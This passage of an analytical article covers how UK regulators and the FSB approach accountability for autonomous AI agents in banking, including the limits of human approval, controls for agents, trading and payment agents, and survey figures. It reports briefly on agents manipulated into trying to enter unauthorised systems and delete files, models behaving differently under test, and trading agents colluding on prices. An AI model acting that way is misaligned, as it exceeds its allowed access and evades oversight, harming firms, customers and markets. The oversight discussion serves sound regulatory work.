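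He recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps. He suggested that firms should be able to show that they test systems both before and after launch, detect when a system moves outside its expected limits, and act on what they find. This outline would help the head of lending in the earlier example, but it does not define reasonable steps. It also does not bind the PRA, or even the FCA, whose board and executives decide what to do with it. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the regime to stay unchanged, with clarification to follow for autonomous AI.

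The FCA's paper on good and poor practice followed on 19 October 2026. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists governance and accountability among the FCA paper's three main subjects and presents the paper as help with applying existing rules. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the paper did little to clarify what regulators expect. If he is right, the committee's question about senior managers still lacks a clear answer.

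Meanwhile, managers may face greater consequences for AI failings. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers are warning of tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA found AI failings at more than 200 firms. In November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting their obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

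Separately, the Treasury, the PRA and the FCA have been working on reforms to the regime itself and began consulting on them in July 2025. Their main aim was to make the regime less burdensome, for example by reducing the number of roles that need advance approval, which is a different task from telling managers what to do about an opaque model. Changes to the PRA's own rules apply to banks, but the FCA's October paper cannot bind the PRA. A bank manager could therefore follow every example in that paper and still face an investigation by the PRA, which fined Abarca.

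## Autonomous agents and the limits of human approval

A senior manager's simplest safeguard against bad AI decisions is to have a person approve each decision before it takes effect, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. For example, a loan officer might sign off each recommendation from a credit model. This works less well with AI agents, which carry out sequences of actions towards a goal with some independence, because they may take far too many actions for a person to approve. In June 2026 Breeden acknowledged this problem and suggested that governance and accountability might have to change.

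### What was new in the Sintra speech

At the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Breeden said that generative AI had moved from producing content on request to agents that could chain actions together by themselves, and that she expected this to make finance more autonomous. She said that regulators had not built their frameworks with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic". She added that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed".

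Breeden had raised some of these points in 2024, when she said that the existing frameworks predated autonomous models and asked where a person should stay in the loop. She also asked what would happen if people challenged years of AI decisions in court and firms owed compensation on a large scale, a question that The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* quotes. By 2026 she had all but ruled out having a person approve everything, and she had moved from asking how governance might improve to suggesting that it might need a different framework.

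teiss' *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI* described the speech as her first signal that AI needs bespoke regulation. This goes further than her words. She said "may", and she did not specify whether the new frameworks would consist of rules, guidance or industry standards.

Other officials had expressed similar doubts. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, thought retaining overall accountability was more important. According to the Bank of England's minutes, members of the AI Consortium had told Breeden and her co-chair in February that human involvement might come under increasing strain as firms moved agents from the back office into markets. Breeden discussed the regulation of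 increasingly autonomous AI again in September, in a video for Knowledge at Wharton's *AI and Financial Regulation* (2026).

### The arithmetic of approval

A hypothetical bank's agents take 50,000 actions a day, such as answering queries, updating records and issuing refunds, and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 1,667 hours a day, or about 208 eight-hour shifts. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Breeden or any bank.

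The bank could cut each review to ten seconds, which would reduce the total to about 17 shifts. But a person can do little more than press a button in ten seconds, so the responsible manager would still struggle to defend the arrangement as a reasonable step, even with a human approving every action.

Consortium members thought agents might shorten decision times so much that the usual ways of escalating a problem to a more senior person would no longer work. Adding more reviewers would not help if the action had to happen within a second.

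### Other ways to control an agent

A bank can control an agent without approving each action, but its managers are then accountable for the controls they chose. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes this as people moving from "operators" to "observers" of AI.

The most direct control is to limit what the agent can do. An agent that answers questions about an account needs to read the balance, but not to change where payments go. In June the Consortium discussed "execution boundaries", which the Bank of England's minutes define as controls separating a language model's probabilistic reasoning from the fixed actions of other systems. Ordinary software blocks any action the model proposes that falls outside the boundary.

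Instructing an agent to behave is a poor substitute for limits on what it can do. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes an FSB case study of a large life insurer, in which tests showed that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. A manager who relies on limits is accountable for where they are set and whether they hold under attack.

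The bank can also require approval only above a threshold, such as refunds over £1,000. If 1% of the 50,000 actions crossed it, reviewers would need about 17 hours a day. The manager would be answerable for the threshold and for everything below it. A thousand mistaken refunds of £50 would cost the bank £50,000 without a person seeing any of them. An agent might also split a large refund into several small ones if nobody had prohibited that.

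Sampling can catch some of these errors, though only afterwards. Suppose one action in a thousand is wrong, or 50 a day, and staff check 500 actions a day at random. Even if they recognise every error they see, they have only about a 40% chance of finding one on the first day. Over five days the chance rises to about 92%, but by then the agents have made some 250 mistakes. That many errors might be acceptable if they are misfiled documents, but hardly if they are payments to fraudsters. The manager has to justify the sample size and the harm the bank accepts before it notices a fault.

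Automated monitoring can cover every action, for example by raising an alert when refunds suddenly double. One Consortium member thought banks might need to monitor the individual components of a system in real time, because errors may become hard to detect. Breeden also mentioned evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, which is another reason to monitor live systems. With monitoring, the manager is accountable for what triggers an alert and whether anyone acts on it.

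Someone must also be able to stop the agent. Consortium members noted that using a kill switch to turn off one system could also impede payments across the financial system. A manager would therefore have to decide in advance who may use the switch and how the bank will keep serving customers afterwards. One Consortium workshop proposed a general procedure for handling failures: identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls prepared beforehand.

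Some Consortium members wondered whether controls tailored to particular uses of AI were compatible with technology-neutral regulation. They can be, because a rule that a bank must be able to halt a faulty process could apply to both an AI agent and a conventional payments program, although the bank would need a different way to stop each one.

The existing accountability rules can accommodate all these controls. A regulator could judge whether a manager took reasonable steps in setting a threshold, just as it judges other management decisions. How strictly it judges is more a matter for guidance than for a new framework.

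### Trading agents and drifting objectives

Breeden's own examples, trading and payments, are harder because the harm may involve agents outside the bank's control. In trading, she returned to her 2024 concern that similar models might make market shocks worse, especially if agents' objectives drifted from their original goals or public policy. If a bank's agent started manipulating prices, the head of trading would have to explain what limits the agent had and why nobody noticed, much as they would for a rogue trader, although no person would have intended the misconduct.

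Responsibility is harder to assign when the misconduct arises from several agents together. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School study that simulated AI programs trading with one another. The programs could end up manipulating prices without communicating, by repeatedly reacting to each other's trades. In a real market, each bank's manager might be able to show that their agent had stayed within its limits.

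The Senior Managers Regime is of limited help here because it assigns responsibility within one firm at a time. Breeden argued that regulators now had to ask whether firms could use models well and also whether the system could observe and contain what those models do. She raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches, and of building public policy objectives into the agents' goals. A bank's managers could be accountable for connecting its agents to a market-wide switch, but somebody outside the bank would have to decide when to use it.

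The Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are simulating trading agents to find out which features of an agent's design might cause herding. If they find such features, regulators could reasonably expect managers to know about them, and a manager would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

### Payments by a customer's agent

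In payments, the agent may belong to the customer. Breeden said people had so far mainly used agents for recommendations and made the payment themselves, but companies were working to automate payment too. A request like her example, "refill my fridge", raises questions about how a customer gives an agent secure consent, particularly for a series of purchases, and who is liable if one of them is wrong or fraudulent.

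For example, a customer might tell an agent to keep the fridge stocked, and the agent might spend £400 at a fake online shop. The customer agreed to purchases in general but never saw this one. The bank may have received what looked like a valid instruction, and the company that built the agent may say the shop deceived the agent.

The manager in charge of payments can answer for how the bank checks consent and screens for fraud, but not for the design of another company's agent. The Senior Managers Regime also cannot determine who should bear the £400 loss, which requires rules or contracts on liability. Breeden noted that the Treasury planned to consult on how payments regulation should adapt to agents. This is her most concrete argument in the speech for changing the framework.

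### How much autonomy firms allow

The Bank and the FCA asked firms about agents in their October 2026 survey. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year, DIGIT reports. Firms could report more than one level of autonomy.

| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
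| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. The most common agents helped staff with office tasks or wrote code. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's summary of a *Financial Times* report.

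These figures are a good reason not to rush. Breeden's most serious scenarios require agents to control money or markets, and very few firms plan to allow that soon. Mills likewise wrote in the FCA's *The Mills Review* that faster technology did not mean anyone should "rush to write rules", although he wanted faster groundwork for safe adoption.

Almost half the firms in the survey already let some agents act within set rules, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their AI, which is one of the main safeguards left when an agent acts without approval for each step. The published figures do not show how far the two groups overlap. One concern is that firms may be adopting agents faster than they adopt the alternatives to human approval.

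However, SS1/23 already requires banks within its scope to monitor their models. If one of these banks does not monitor its agents, supervisors need to enforce the existing expectation more than they need a new rule.

Firms' plans can also change faster than regulation. The share of firms using agents for automated customer communications was 16%, or 34% including planned deployments. Breeden cited research showing that the length of software tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every four months in 2024, compared with every seven months in 2019. The PRA gave banks a year to prepare for SS1/23 after publishing it, so regulators may be late if they wait for agents to start trading widely before drafting a rule.

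Other surveys suggest that autonomy is already common. CIO Dive cites a Cloud Security Alliance report in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The second figure may be high largely because an agent that acts within fixed rules could count as autonomous. The British survey's separate categories are more useful for deciding who should approve what. But that survey covers only the firms' own agents, so its low figure for payments offers little reassurance about agents that technology companies offer to bank customers.

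### What the FSB and the FPC want

The Financial Stability Board published 12 practices for adopting AI in October 2026. Four cover governing AI across the firm, including clear responsibilities, and eight cover managing it, from risk assessment to the use of outside suppliers. The tenth is human oversight in proportion to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each use. The practices are voluntary, and the June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), stated that adopting them would not release a firm from its domestic legal obligations.

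The final version was stricter about agents than the draft. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and should oversee higher-risk uses more intensively, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Such triggers reserve people's attention for the actions that matter most. They are therefore compatible with Breeden's view that people cannot approve everything, though the change may look like a retreat from the doubts officials voiced in May.

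The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The change was sensible because an agent, unlike an employee, cannot share the blame for a bad decision.

The FPC, of which Breeden is a member, discussed agents on 19 November with the committees responsible for the PRA and for financial market infrastructure. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), they jointly judged that recent incidents had shown agents become more likely to act against the intentions of their developers and users as they take on more complex tasks with little human involvement. The FPC called for robust access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, including by specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

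These resemble the alternatives to human approval, but the FPC did not propose a new accountability framework for agents. It thought existing regulation might help as firms relied more on AI providers, but conceded that the critical third parties regime would only partly address some of the risks.

Breeden said in June that the AI Consortium was exploring the governance questions she raised. It is unclear whether the consortium has published its report. Even if it has, a bank would still need the PRA or the FCA to tell it how many of its agents' actions a person must approve.
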